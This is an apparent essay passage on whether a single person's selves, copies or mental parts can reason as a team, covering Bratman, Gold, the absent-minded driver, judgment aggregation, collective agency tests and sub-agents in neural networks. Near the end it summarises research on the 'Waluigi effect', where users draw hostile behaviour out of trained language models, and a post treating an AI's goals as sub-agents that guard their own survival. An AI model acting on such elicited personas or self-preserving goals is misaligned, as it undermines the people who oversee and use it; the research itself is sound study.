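Bratman also has to explain why people should not stick to every plan. In a case invented by Gregory Kavka, a person receives a large reward for intending to drink a disgusting toxin, before the time comes to drink it. Drinking it as planned would connect her present to her past, but she would regret it afterwards, whereas the woman at the party would regret dropping her resolution. Bratman concludes that people have to fit their actions to their later attitudes as well as their earlier plans.

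Bratman's account and Gold's differ most clearly when there was no earlier plan. Suppose a colleague brings in a cake, and a man who has never thought about cake at work is tempted to eat half of it. In Gold's account, he can resist by asking what is best for him over time, but in Bratman's he needs some relevant plan or general policy to draw on.

Bratman's account is more helpful when neither option is better. Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, he may act on something he values both times, but Bratman thinks he governs his life less well over time. There may be no answer to what is best for him over time, so he can't conclude from team reasoning alone that he should keep to his decision. Gold could say that the remembered plan picks out one of the acceptable options.

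### Are the selves like members of a team?

Edward McClennen proposed that a person's selves at different times can make a fair bargain with each other. All the biscuit eater's selves prefer one biscuit to none, so each could gain if the later ones cooperated. Bratman objects that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, so it can't respond to whether the later self keeps the bargain.

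Thoma doubts that this is decisive, since people can keep a promise to someone who has died. She objects instead that the later self never agreed to anything. She adapts David Hume's example of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. Suppose a farmer returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, expecting help in return. Helping the neighbour might be nice, but the farmer made no agreement, and instrumental rationality doesn't require him to help if he doesn't care about being nice. If the earlier and later selves are instead one agent, she has changed her mind and has no reason to act on preferences she no longer has.

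Gold answers that the earlier and later selves, as time-slices, may well be separate, and that the later one owes the earlier one nothing. But both belong to the same person, and the later self can identify with that person. This answer works better for team reasoning than it would for a bargain, because team reasoners don't need an agreement.

Thoma's own solution is a more serious rival. Perhaps the woman's deeper desires never change, and the first biscuit only confuses her about what she wants. Resisting the second would then be rational in the ordinary way, without a team. Gold can reply that a person may know she will regret the second biscuit and still judge, for the moment, that it is worth it. Thoma also mentions a woman who resolves not to have an epidural and asks for one during labour. In this case, the later preference may show what she really cares about. Gold's account can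 allow for this if the best plan for the person over time factors in the pain, but the woman may find it hard to tell which of her judgements belong to the person over time.

The selves also can't confirm that they have common knowledge, as people at a meeting can. Jo 1 can predict what Jo 2 will do, and Jo 2 can remember what Jo 1 did, but neither can ask the other anything. Bacharach's version of team reasoning suits them better than the simple version, because it requires only an estimate of how likely the others are to do their part.

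Later selves also inherit the results of what earlier ones did. Jo 3 takes the exam with whatever knowledge the others have left her, and she can't reward or punish them. Bratman thinks a closer comparison is several generations building a cathedral together, where each generation affects only those after it.

He finds that a single person's plans contain partial counterparts of his conditions for acting together. Someone who decides before an interview how to answer certain questions intends to carry out the plan through her later intention. During the interview, she fills in the details to fit what she decided earlier. He calls this acting "together" with oneself, but only as a metaphor. He thinks there is literally one agent, who acts at different times.

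If he is right, the members of Gold's team are not themselves agents. Gold can accept this as a claim about what people are, because she uses time-slices only as a model. But the model leaves open how long a time-slice lasts. Theorists usually draw the boundaries around important decisions, and often where preferences change, so we should expect the selves on either side to disagree. The model can represent a person's conflict, but it doesn't show that she contained several agents before anyone drew the boundaries.

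### Can I owe it to myself?

Gilbert's theory is harder to apply to one person. Sophia's decision to have lunch at Café Rosso binds her only until she changes her mind, which she can do alone. A resolution to stop at one biscuit seems no different. Gold's own comparison supports this. She likens each time-slice to a government and its intentions to laws that later governments can repeal, whereas promises to other people are more like treaties.

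Treating the time-slices as parties to a joint commitment would not help. The later self has not yet expressed any readiness when the earlier one makes the resolution, so she would not be bound by it. Even if she could somehow join in, she could never properly leave, because she would need the agreement of an earlier self who no longer exists.

Some philosophers nevertheless defend promises and duties to oneself, but they have to answer an argument that Marcus Singer made famous. If I owe you something, you can release me from it. So if I owed myself something, I could release myself whenever I liked, and the obligation would not bind me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* treats this as the central paradox of the subject.

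Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), accepts that people can release themselves from duties they owe themselves and argues that this is coherent. On this view, the woman may have owed it to herself to stop at one biscuit until she let herself off. Paul Schofield objects that a duty she could waive so easily would not bind her as duties do. This is the main worry about temptation, because she is most likely to release herself when she most needs the promise.

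Others limit when a release counts. *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) argues that people can release themselves only if they do so autonomously, and it does not divide the person into earlier and later selves. On this view, someone overwhelmed by a craving could not release herself. But J. L. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly, and a calm decision to have another biscuit may be autonomous.

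In Allen Habib's view, whether someone may break a promise to himself depends on the reason. The Prindle Institute's *New Year's Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising* illustrates this with Calvin, who has promised himself to eat healthy breakfasts. He may be justified in breaking the promise if he is trapped in a chocolate cereal factory with nothing else to eat, but not if he just feels like eating chocolate cereal. This view seems closer to how people treat serious resolutions, and it gives the promise some force against a passing desire.

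If any of these defences works, a person can have an obligation to herself, but she still doesn't have a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. She can change her mind without anyone else's agreement, and nobody can make the kind of demand that Marta could make of José while he was still on the street. Jo 3 may reproach herself for resting, but it is too late for her to demand that Jo 2 study.

Another possibility is that a time-slice owes something to the whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* describes a similar idea in Rousseau, who held that citizens can have duties to the sovereign people although the sovereign can't bind itself. Each citizen is only part of the sovereign, so his duty to it is not simply a duty to himself. But other citizens can hold him to that duty, whereas when Jo 2 considers resting, she is the only one present who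 can speak for Jo.

### A we-mode without a "we"?

A sequence of selves meets more of Tuomela's criteria. Jo 2 can study because Jo's goal is to pass the exam, even if she has no wish to study that day, which is much like acting for a group reason. The pass-fail exam also fits the collectivity condition, because if Jo passes, her goal is achieved for all the time-slices who had it, though only Jo 3 is there to enjoy it. The condition doesn't fit the Saturday films so well, because each time-slice may want her own evening out.

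Collective commitment is harder to apply to Jo, because Jo 1 has nobody present to commit herself with and Jo 2 can't ask anyone for permission to leave. That leaves the weaker practical "ought" that Tuomela also allows, by which Jo ought to study today because otherwise she can't pass.

Tuomela's argument from changing membership works especially well for a single person over time. Her time-slices are all replaced, yet she can work towards the same degree for years, and it would be strange to say that the degree was the goal of any one time-slice.

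Tuomela's view of group agents as fictitious, however, is hard to apply to one person over time. The members of a household are clearly agents, even if the household may not be one, but it is doubtful whether Jo 1 and Jo 2 are agents at all, though Jo clearly is. A theory that explains the whole by the attitudes of its members therefore needs a fuller account of Jo 1 and Jo 2 than of Anna, Ben and Carla, who could each have painted a window frame without belonging to any household.

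## What should an agent do that forgets, or that exists in copies?

Jo's selves had trouble cooperating because they wanted different things. But someone whose goal never changes can also fail to coordinate with herself if she can't remember what she has done.

### Hi-Lo over two days

Suppose Nina must press one of two buttons, Hi or Lo, on Monday and again on Tuesday. She wins 2 if she presses Hi both times, 1 if Lo both times, and nothing otherwise. If she remembers on Tuesday what she pressed on Monday, she will match it. She knows this on Monday, so she presses Hi.

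Now suppose that by Tuesday Nina has forgotten which button she pressed on Monday. Game theorists call it imperfect recall when a player loses information she once had. Suppose also that she has a habit of pressing Lo. On Monday she expects to press Lo on Tuesday, so Lo is worth 1 to her and Hi is worth nothing. On Tuesday she assumes that she pressed Lo on Monday, so Lo is better again. Changing her choice on only one day would leave her worse off, though pressing Hi on both days would give her twice as much as pressing Lo on both.

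Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives an example with this structure. A plan that a player can't improve by changing her choice at any single point is the best plan if she remembers everything, but it can be a bad plan if she forgets.

Nina is a clearer case for team reasoning within one person than someone facing temptation. She wants the same thing on both days, so caring more about her other self wouldn't help. Asking what she should do over the two days together does help, because pressing Hi twice is the best of the four possible plans. She could also have made this plan on Sunday and remembered it, even if she forgot what she pressed on Monday. Team reasoning matters more if she made no plan or has forgotten it.

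### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man sits in a bar planning his midnight drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike. Nina knows what day it is, but when the driver reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. This is absentmindedness, which *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes from ordinary forgetfulness. An absent-minded agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision.

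If the driver always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving his choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so on average he gets

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

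Suppose first that he has no way to randomise, so he plans to continue. When he sees an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth 2 on average, while continuing is worth 1. He now wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

The same conflict arises if he can randomise. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, he sees the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so any exit he sees is the first with probability 3/5. Choosing a new probability *p* for the rest of the drive would be worth 4*p* − 3*p*² at the first exit and 4 − 3*p* at the second. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*², which is greatest at *p* = 1/3, so he would now want to continue half as often as he planned. The only plan he would not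 want to revise at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, but when he is planning in the bar, that is worth only about 1.19.

### What can he change at an exit?

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They argued that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, so he should take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Leaving is worth 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first it is worth 2, because he then has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of reaching the motel. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are equally good, he has no reason to change his plan.

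In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call these assumptions plausible but not compelling. Aumann and his co-authors had said that only some "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control his choice at another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process assures the driver that if he changes his mind at one exit, he won't do the same in identical circumstances later. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, similarly object that if two time-slices of one person reason in the same way, they would probably change their choice together.

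Another weakness is that bad plans can pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, as Wei Dai points out in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. In the driver's problem only the best plan passes, but suppose Nina forgets what day it is as well as what she pressed. If she assumes that she presses Lo on the other day, she should press Lo today, so pressing Lo on both days passes the test. The test removes the conflict between the bar and the road, but it doesn't solve Nina's coordination problem.

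Suppose instead that the driver assumes he will do the same at both exits. The probability that he is at the first exit then depends on his choice, because the more often he continues, the more often he sees the second exit. Averaging his expected payoff over every exit he sees gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is greatest when *p* is about 0.53. Milano and Perea defend this answer with a different argument, that when the driver sees an exit, he learns that he isn't already on the road to the disastrous area. They also show that, in their model, any other way of revising his beliefs would let someone sell him a set of bets on which he is certain to lose.

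But a commenter on Dai's post objects that this calculation counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, although the trip yields only one payoff. A man who made this drive every night and continued with probability 0.53 would average 1.28, less than the 1.33 he could have had.

Counting every exit separately can still be right for bets, because each bet pays separately, whereas the driver gets only one payoff per trip, however many exits he sees. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, imagine a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. At each exit, someone offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, the probability of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket bought then would lose $5 on average. At an exit she can't identify, the probability is 1/3, so a ticket gains about $3.33 on average. She should buy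 one at every exit, which gains $5 a trip on average.

He could also give each complete trip the probability it had in the bar, and divide that probability equally between the exits on it. Combining the two ways of counting with the two assumptions about what he can change gives four answers for how often he should continue:

| | Only the choice at this exit changes | The choices at both exits change together |
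|---|---|---|
| Count every exit he sees | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| Count every trip once | 0.74 | 2/3 |

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the two combinations that lead to 2/3 in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The top-left one uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The bottom-right one uses evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent could expect on learning that it had taken that action. The driver gets the best answer from either theory if he uses the right way of counting for that theory.

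The causal and evidential tests differ in Hi-Lo. If Nina doesn't know what day it is, the causal test allows "always Lo" but the evidential test does not, because it treats a change today as a change on both days. If she does know the day, Tewolde and colleagues' evidential test treats Monday and Tuesday as separate decisions, so "always Lo" passes both tests. She can be sure of ruling it out only by comparing whole plans, as a team reasoner does. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit. He favours "updateless" decision theory, under which the driver should do so, though he finds it unsatisfying that the theory doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit.

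However, finding the best plan can be very difficult. Tewolde and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, as is finding a plan that passes their evidential test, so there is probably no fast method for either that works for every game. A plan passes the causal test if no small change to its probabilities would bring an immediate gain, so an agent can look for one through gradual improvements. But this can lead to the wrong plan. If Nina doesn't know the day and presses Hi less than a third of the time, pressing it slightly more often makes her worse off, so gradual improvement leads her to "always Lo".

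### A partnership as one forgetful player

Game theorists also use forgetting to model groups. In bridge, North and South are partners and want the same result, but each bids after seeing only their own cards. Game theorists can treat the partnership as a single player who knows North's cards on North's turn to bid, but has forgotten everything except the bids by South's turn.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar interpretation that Isbell gave in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share interests and act on different occasions. The organisation may seem to forget because its agents can't communicate well, or because it has to keep their instructions simple. In one proof, Tewolde and colleagues use the same connection to show that planning is hard for a forgetful player. They start from the problem of finding the best joint plan for several players with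 identical payoffs.

Modelling a partnership this way doesn't explain why each partner should choose as part of a single player, which is what a theory of team reasoning has to explain.

The model can also leave out something the partners are able to do. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see the enemy but can't describe the enemy's position to the officer in charge of the artillery. The first officer may still be able to send the order to fire, but a model in which one player forgets the position would leave out that order.

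Tewolde and colleagues apply the idea to software. Many users may run copies of one agent, each with different information, and it can be useful to treat the copies as a single agent that forgets. Copies that can't tell which one they are are like the driver, who can't tell which exit he is at. Bridge partners know where they are sitting, so they are more like Nina when she knows the day. Isbell proved that randomising can improve on the best fixed plan only in cases like the driver's.

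### Three other routes to the same choice

If Nina plays Hi-Lo with an exact copy of herself, she may not need to think of the two of them as a team. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) compares team reasoning with two other ideas that recommend the same choice in such games.

One answer is Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality. If every player in a game is in the same position and there is a uniquely rational choice, all rational players will find it and make it. Each player can therefore ignore outcomes in which they choose differently and pick the best of the rest. In Hi-Lo, both choosing Hi gives each player 2 and both choosing Lo gives each player 1, so they choose Hi.

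The other is the economist John Roemer's Kantian optimisation. A player chooses the action that would be best for her if everyone chose it, whether or not she believes the others will. Critics call this magical thinking, because she seems to choose as if she could control what the others do. Istrate answers that he is describing a way people reason, not recommending it. Roemer accepts that the connection with Kant is loose.

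Nina can also reason evidentially, treating her own choice as a sign of what her copy will choose. Suppose she thinks they will choose alike with probability *r*. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 2*r* to her and defecting is worth *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*. She should therefore cooperate if *r* is above 3/4, and with an exact copy *r* is close to 1.

### Where the routes part

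The four kinds of reasoner differ most clearly when the partner isn't a copy. If Nina's partner is a stranger whose choice is uncorrelated with hers, *r* is 1/2 and an evidential reasoner defects. Superrationality gives her no guidance unless she thinks the stranger is superrational too. A Kantian optimiser cooperates even if she is sure that he will defect. A team reasoner's choice depends on the version of the theory, but she can cooperate with someone quite unlike her if she is assured that he will do his part.

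Copies may also have opposed goals, for instance if two copies of one program bargain for different customers. Suppose they are dividing 4 units, and each can push or yield. If they do the same thing, they get 2 each. If only one pushes, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. No outcome is better for both than another, so team reasoning doesn't favour any plan. Superrationality and Kantian optimisation don't help either, since each copy gets 2 whether both push or both yield. But evidential reasoning does give an answer. If a copy thinks the other will do the same as it with probability *r*, it values pushing at 3 − *r* and yielding at 1 + *r*, so it should push unless it is certain that the other will do the same. A copy that reasons this way is considering its own payoff, not what "we" should do, and the same is true of two selfish copies that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for evidential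 reasons.

Copies have an advantage when the team's best options are tied. Suppose two players win 5 each if both choose red or both choose blue, and nothing otherwise. The team's objective gives them no reason to prefer either colour. Two exact copies in identical situations will match anyway, because any quirk that makes one choose red will make the other choose red too. Kantian optimisers who aren't copies can fail badly. Istrate shows that if three players choose at random among four equally good options, their average payoff can fall to a sixteenth of what they would get by matching.

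In other games, the best outcome requires the players to do different things. Istrate gives this example:

| | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10, 10 | 100, 200 |
| S | 200, 100 | 6, 6 |

If both players must choose the same option, their best choice is C, which gives them 10 each. If they may randomise but must use the same probabilities, they should choose C about 51% of the time, which gives them 79 each on average. A team that wants the highest average payoff would have one player choose C and the other S, for an average of 150. Either player could be the one to choose S, so they need a way to settle who does, such as a custom that the older one chooses it. Copies of the same age would need some other difference between them. In Istrate's solution, the players have different numbers and tell each other the results of two coin tosses. One player chooses S if the coins match, and the other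 chooses it if they don't.

Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" is a larger game of this kind. Each of twenty people may send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if nobody else sends theirs. If all of them or none of them send their names, nobody wins. If each sends their name with probability 1/20, somebody wins about 38% of the time. A team could agree that only the person whose name comes first alphabetically should send it, and somebody would always win.

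The driver has the same difficulty, because he needs to continue at one exit and leave at the other. Team reasoning can't get him home every time, since the members of a team can play different parts in a plan only if they can tell which member they are.

Istrate extends Kantian optimisation to games like these by letting all the players follow a common program that treats them symmetrically. Every solution he counts as Kantian is also best by some team objective, but some solutions that are best for a team aren't Kantian. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team might want one member to cooperate while the other defects, as when parents make a sacrifice for a child. Istrate doesn't count this as Kantian, since it favours one player over the other. His result compares the outcomes each theory allows, not how people reach them, and a Kantian optimiser need not think of herself as part of any group.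 The result also depends on allowing the team almost any objective. If teams could pursue only mutual benefit, as Karpus and Radzvilas measure it, they would reject that sacrifice too.

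## Can the parts of one mind form a "we"?

People often talk about an inner conflict as if it involved several agents. Someone might say, "Part of me wants to finish this tonight, and part of me wants to watch a film." These parts would exist at the same time, unlike Jo's successive selves, and they would want different things, unlike Nina and her copy.

Such parts may together behave as a single agent, with goals that the whole pursues consistently. This is different from the parts themselves thinking as members of a "we", and neither implies the other. A company may pursue profit effectively while most of its staff think only about their own pay, and two friends may think of themselves as a team but never get anything done.

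### Three judges and a contract

It is hard to treat a system of parts as one agent if its views contradict each other. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show how easily this can happen, using a court with three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
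|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, and all three accept the law. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to each question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox.

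List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a voting procedure must work for any combination of individually consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and decide every proposition by the same rule, based only on the votes on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee that the group takes a side on every question without contradicting itself.

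The three judges show why. Their votes have equal weight, so only the number of votes matters. Three propositions have two votes each: that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court must accept the opposite of each, since it has to take a side. It then contradicts itself too, because it holds that the defendant is liable even though there was no valid contract and he didn't break one.

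There may be no reason to give the parts of a mind equal weight, but unequal weights solve the court's problem only if one judge can outvote the other two together, in which case the court just repeats that judge's opinions. If each judge has less than half the total weight, any two can still outvote the third, and the court still contradicts itself.

A better solution is to stop deciding every proposition by a vote on it. The judges could vote on the contract and the breach, and derive the verdict from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three members think he isn't. Or they could vote only on liability and adopt no collective view about the reasons, but then the court couldn't explain its verdict. A group that wants consistent views on all the questions therefore needs a way to check its judgments against each other as well as count votes. A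 mind whose parts disagree needs something similar, though the parts needn't do the checking.

If the court works out its verdict from the premises, it holds a view that most of its members reject, which raises the question of whether it has a mind of its own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes testing this on the US Supreme Court by comparing how much later cases rely on reasons that a majority of the justices supported with how much they rely on stated premises that only a minority supported. Equal influence would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own, while greater influence for the majority's reasons would suggest that its views reduce to those of its members. But later judges decide how to use a precedent, so equal influence might only show that they treat the Court as one author.

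### A test from the outside

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a more general behavioural test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a goal, correctly predicts what the group does. The model must still predict correctly when someone intervenes, for example by changing the payoffs.

The test has four steps:

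1. Describe the parts in a detailed model, including what each can do, what each is trying to achieve, and how their choices affect the world.
2. Describe the whole in a simpler model with one agent.
3. Say which events and interventions in the detailed model correspond to which in the simpler one.
4. Check that intervening on the parts and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simpler model.

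In either model, an agent is something that responds rationally to a utility function in every situation the interventions could create. By this definition, even a stone could be described as an agent that doesn't care what happens, so Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two situations. They prove that a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if the parts that make up its decision never change their behaviour in response to anything, provided the simpler model keeps all the detail about what the agent observes.

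Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose the action with the highest prediction. The system as a whole seems to aim at the reward itself, though neither part does.

Suppose the actor can go left or right, and ends up in either a good place, with an 80% chance of a reward, or a bad place, with a 20% chance. Going left leads to the good place a quarter of the time, and going right three quarters of the time. An accurate critic predicts a 35% chance of a reward for going left and 65% for going right, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the rewards in the two places, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices in both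 cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for any such probabilities, so the system passes their test.

This result solves a puzzle that Zachary Kenton and colleagues raised in 2023. A standard analysis of the two parts suggests that neither has an incentive to influence where the system ends up, yet the whole system clearly has one. The single-agent model explains why, but it leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions. The result also assumes that the critic already predicts accurately, which it may not do while it is still learning.

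Giving the parts a shared goal isn't always enough to make them one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents in a game with Hi-Lo payoffs. If each makes the best reply to the other, they may end up on Lo. A single agent choosing for both would always pick Hi, so the pair fails the test for being one agent.

They pass if each instead chooses as a "first mover", assuming that the other will make the best reply. Both then choose Hi. This resembles the strong Stackelberg reasoning that Gold and Colman discuss. The pair behaves as one agent, although neither player has asked what "we" should do.

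### Five countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also apply their test to a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. Each country sets its level of pollution by one of three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level that gives them the highest total utility. A system of payments makes honesty the best policy.
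- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under a random dictator, chance picks one citizen, whose preferences decide.

The interventions make citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate these changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in five national goals. They then used a model with one agent per country to predict pollution after 500 new interventions. For comparison, the baseline always predicts the level without any intervention. The table gives the average errors, added up over the five countries:

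| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | down 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | up 9.3% |

The VCG result is the least surprising, because the experimenters chose the same form for the countries' utilities as for the citizens'. The sum of the citizens' utilities also has this form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The remaining error comes from learning the translation. Median voting doesn't guarantee this match, so its result is better evidence that the test can detect agents nobody built into the simulation.

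The random dictator is harder to interpret. Pollution depends heavily on which citizen is picked, which also explains why the baseline error is so large. On any one occasion, the country does what one rational citizen wants, so it isn't acting incoherently. But next time it may do what a different citizen wants, and no single national goal predicts its choices well.

Each of these citizens pursues her own utility rather than thinking as a member of a "we", and honest voting under the VCG rule is in her interest. If a country of such citizens can be an agent, a mind can presumably be one even if its parts are entirely selfish.

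### Sub-agents in a neural network

The parts in these examples were given in advance, but a neural network doesn't come with labelled sub-agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes such sub-agents mathematically. The paper treats an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours more. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. Language models learn by maximising the same quantity, log probability, for their training text.

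Sub-agents can combine into a larger agent in two main ways. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each sub-agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them across sub-agents, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A sub-agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

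Suppose one part of a person favours work over films, and another favours films over work, but both are keen on a walk. With equal weights, the pools look like this:

| | Work | Film | Walk | First part's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 29.9% | 0.1% | 70% | −0.62 |
| Second part alone | 0.1% | 29.9% | 70% | – |
| Linear pool | 15% | 15% | 70% | −1.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.4% | 2.4% | 95.3% | −0.53 |

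The second part's results are the same by symmetry. Both parts lose from linear pooling, because each gets the other's favourite 15% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictator and prove that it can never make one sub-agent better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling almost rules out any outcome that either part strongly dislikes, so the person usually goes for a walk and both parts gain.

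The parts can't all gain from pooling when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives work a probability of 80% and the other gives it 60%, the pool lies somewhere between them, so the part that wants work more always loses. Even with more outcomes, some sets of parts can't all gain from a logarithmic pool, whatever their weights.

"Gain" has a slightly odd meaning here. By its own measure, the first part would do even better, at −0.36, if the person always went for a walk, and it doesn't need the second part for that. The model shows when the parts' preferences are compatible, but not that the parts have solved a problem neither could solve alone, as players do when they reach Hi.

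What benefits the whole may not benefit every part either. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a larger one while some of its own sub-agents lose. For example, a person may be better off in a hard-working team even though the part of her that wants to sleep is worse off.

Lee and colleagues also apply the model to the "Waluigi effect". After developers train a language model to be helpful, users may find it easier to bring out the opposite behaviour, such as hostility. Lee and colleagues call the helpful persona Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after two characters in Nintendo's games. If training gives Luigi a much larger weight but is allowed to change the language model's overall behaviour only slightly, Waluigi's weight must rise unless the weights of other helpful sub-agents fall. They prove that drawing Waluigi out and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes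 more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small change in the language model.

These theorems are about a mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues say that its sub-agents need not correspond to any persona or circuit that researchers could find in a real network. They also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of different sub-agents, so the existence of such a division is not enough to show that a network contains several agents.

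The talk *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. Such a theory should treat the whole and its parts as the same type of thing. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Lee and colleagues meet it because pooling probabilities yields probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues also meet it. But a theory could meet this requirement without explaining how the parts think about each other.

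### Bargains and coalitions

Bargaining is one way for selfish parts to produce an orderly whole. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie describes the ego as emerging from an internal marketplace, much as order emerges from Adam Smith's invisible hand. He sees the will as a bargaining situation, like the "will" of nations. He thinks people can achieve only partial consistency this way, and that their most effective method has compulsive side effects.

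If Ainslie is right about the mind, a person could have a will even if none of her interests aimed at the good of the whole person. Like Searle's business school graduates, those interests would not be cooperating, however good the result.

Bargaining and team reasoning can also lead to different choices. Suppose one part of a person wants to work, another wants to watch films, and they have ten free hours to divide. If they don't agree, she dithers and gets only two hours of work and four of films, wasting the other four. Bargainers who split the wasted hours equally would settle on four hours of work and six of films. If she then blocks the film sites, so that dithering would yield only two hours of each, they would settle on five and five. A team reasoner asks which division is best for the person. If that is seven hours of work and three of films, it remains the best division whatever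 would have happened without an agreement.

The difference is smaller if the team wants mutual benefit. Sugden, like Karpus and Radzvilas, holds that the team's objective depends on what each member could get without cooperating, so blocking the film sites might change the team's plan too. But a bargainer still has reason to break the agreement once she can gain by doing so, whereas a team reasoner does not as long as she identifies with the team.

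Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, faces this problem in *Coalitional agency* (2024). He had argued that an AI's goals may become more systematic as it becomes more intelligent, until it pursues a single simple goal. In this post he considers why that might not happen. He makes three assumptions:

- We can treat an agent's goals as sub-agents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, including their own survival.
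- The agent also has the goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargains between this goal and the others determine how its goals change.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

On this view, an early goal can keep its influence even after other goals become much more sophisticated. Ngo compares this to his childhood goals, which still influence him, and to the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against central power ever since.

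Nobody outside the agent enforces these agreements, so Ngo asks what could make them binding. A later, wiser sub-agent may find that an earlier one made a promise that takes a great sacrifice to keep. He suggests that the later one might keep it because, if it breaks its past self's commitments, nothing stops its future self from breaking the ones it makes now. This is close to Ainslie's account of willpower and faces the same objection, that a sub-agent may hope to make just one exception. Ngo calls his ideas speculative and vague, and sees finding out whether this kind of self-trust exists as a main goal of further research.

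He also worries that a coalition may stop working if every sub-agent has a say in every decision. One remedy would be to give each sub-agent its own area of responsibility. Another would be to reorganise them occasionally, but they may not trust whoever does the reorganising to respect their interests. Joint commitments in Gilbert's sense would help with trust, if sub-agents could make them.

### What would a part have to do?

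Team reasoning requires less of a part than the other two theories do, but the actor and the critic still don't meet its requirements. The actor compares its own actions using the critic's predictions, and the critic fits its predictions to the rewards. Neither compares combinations of what the two could do.

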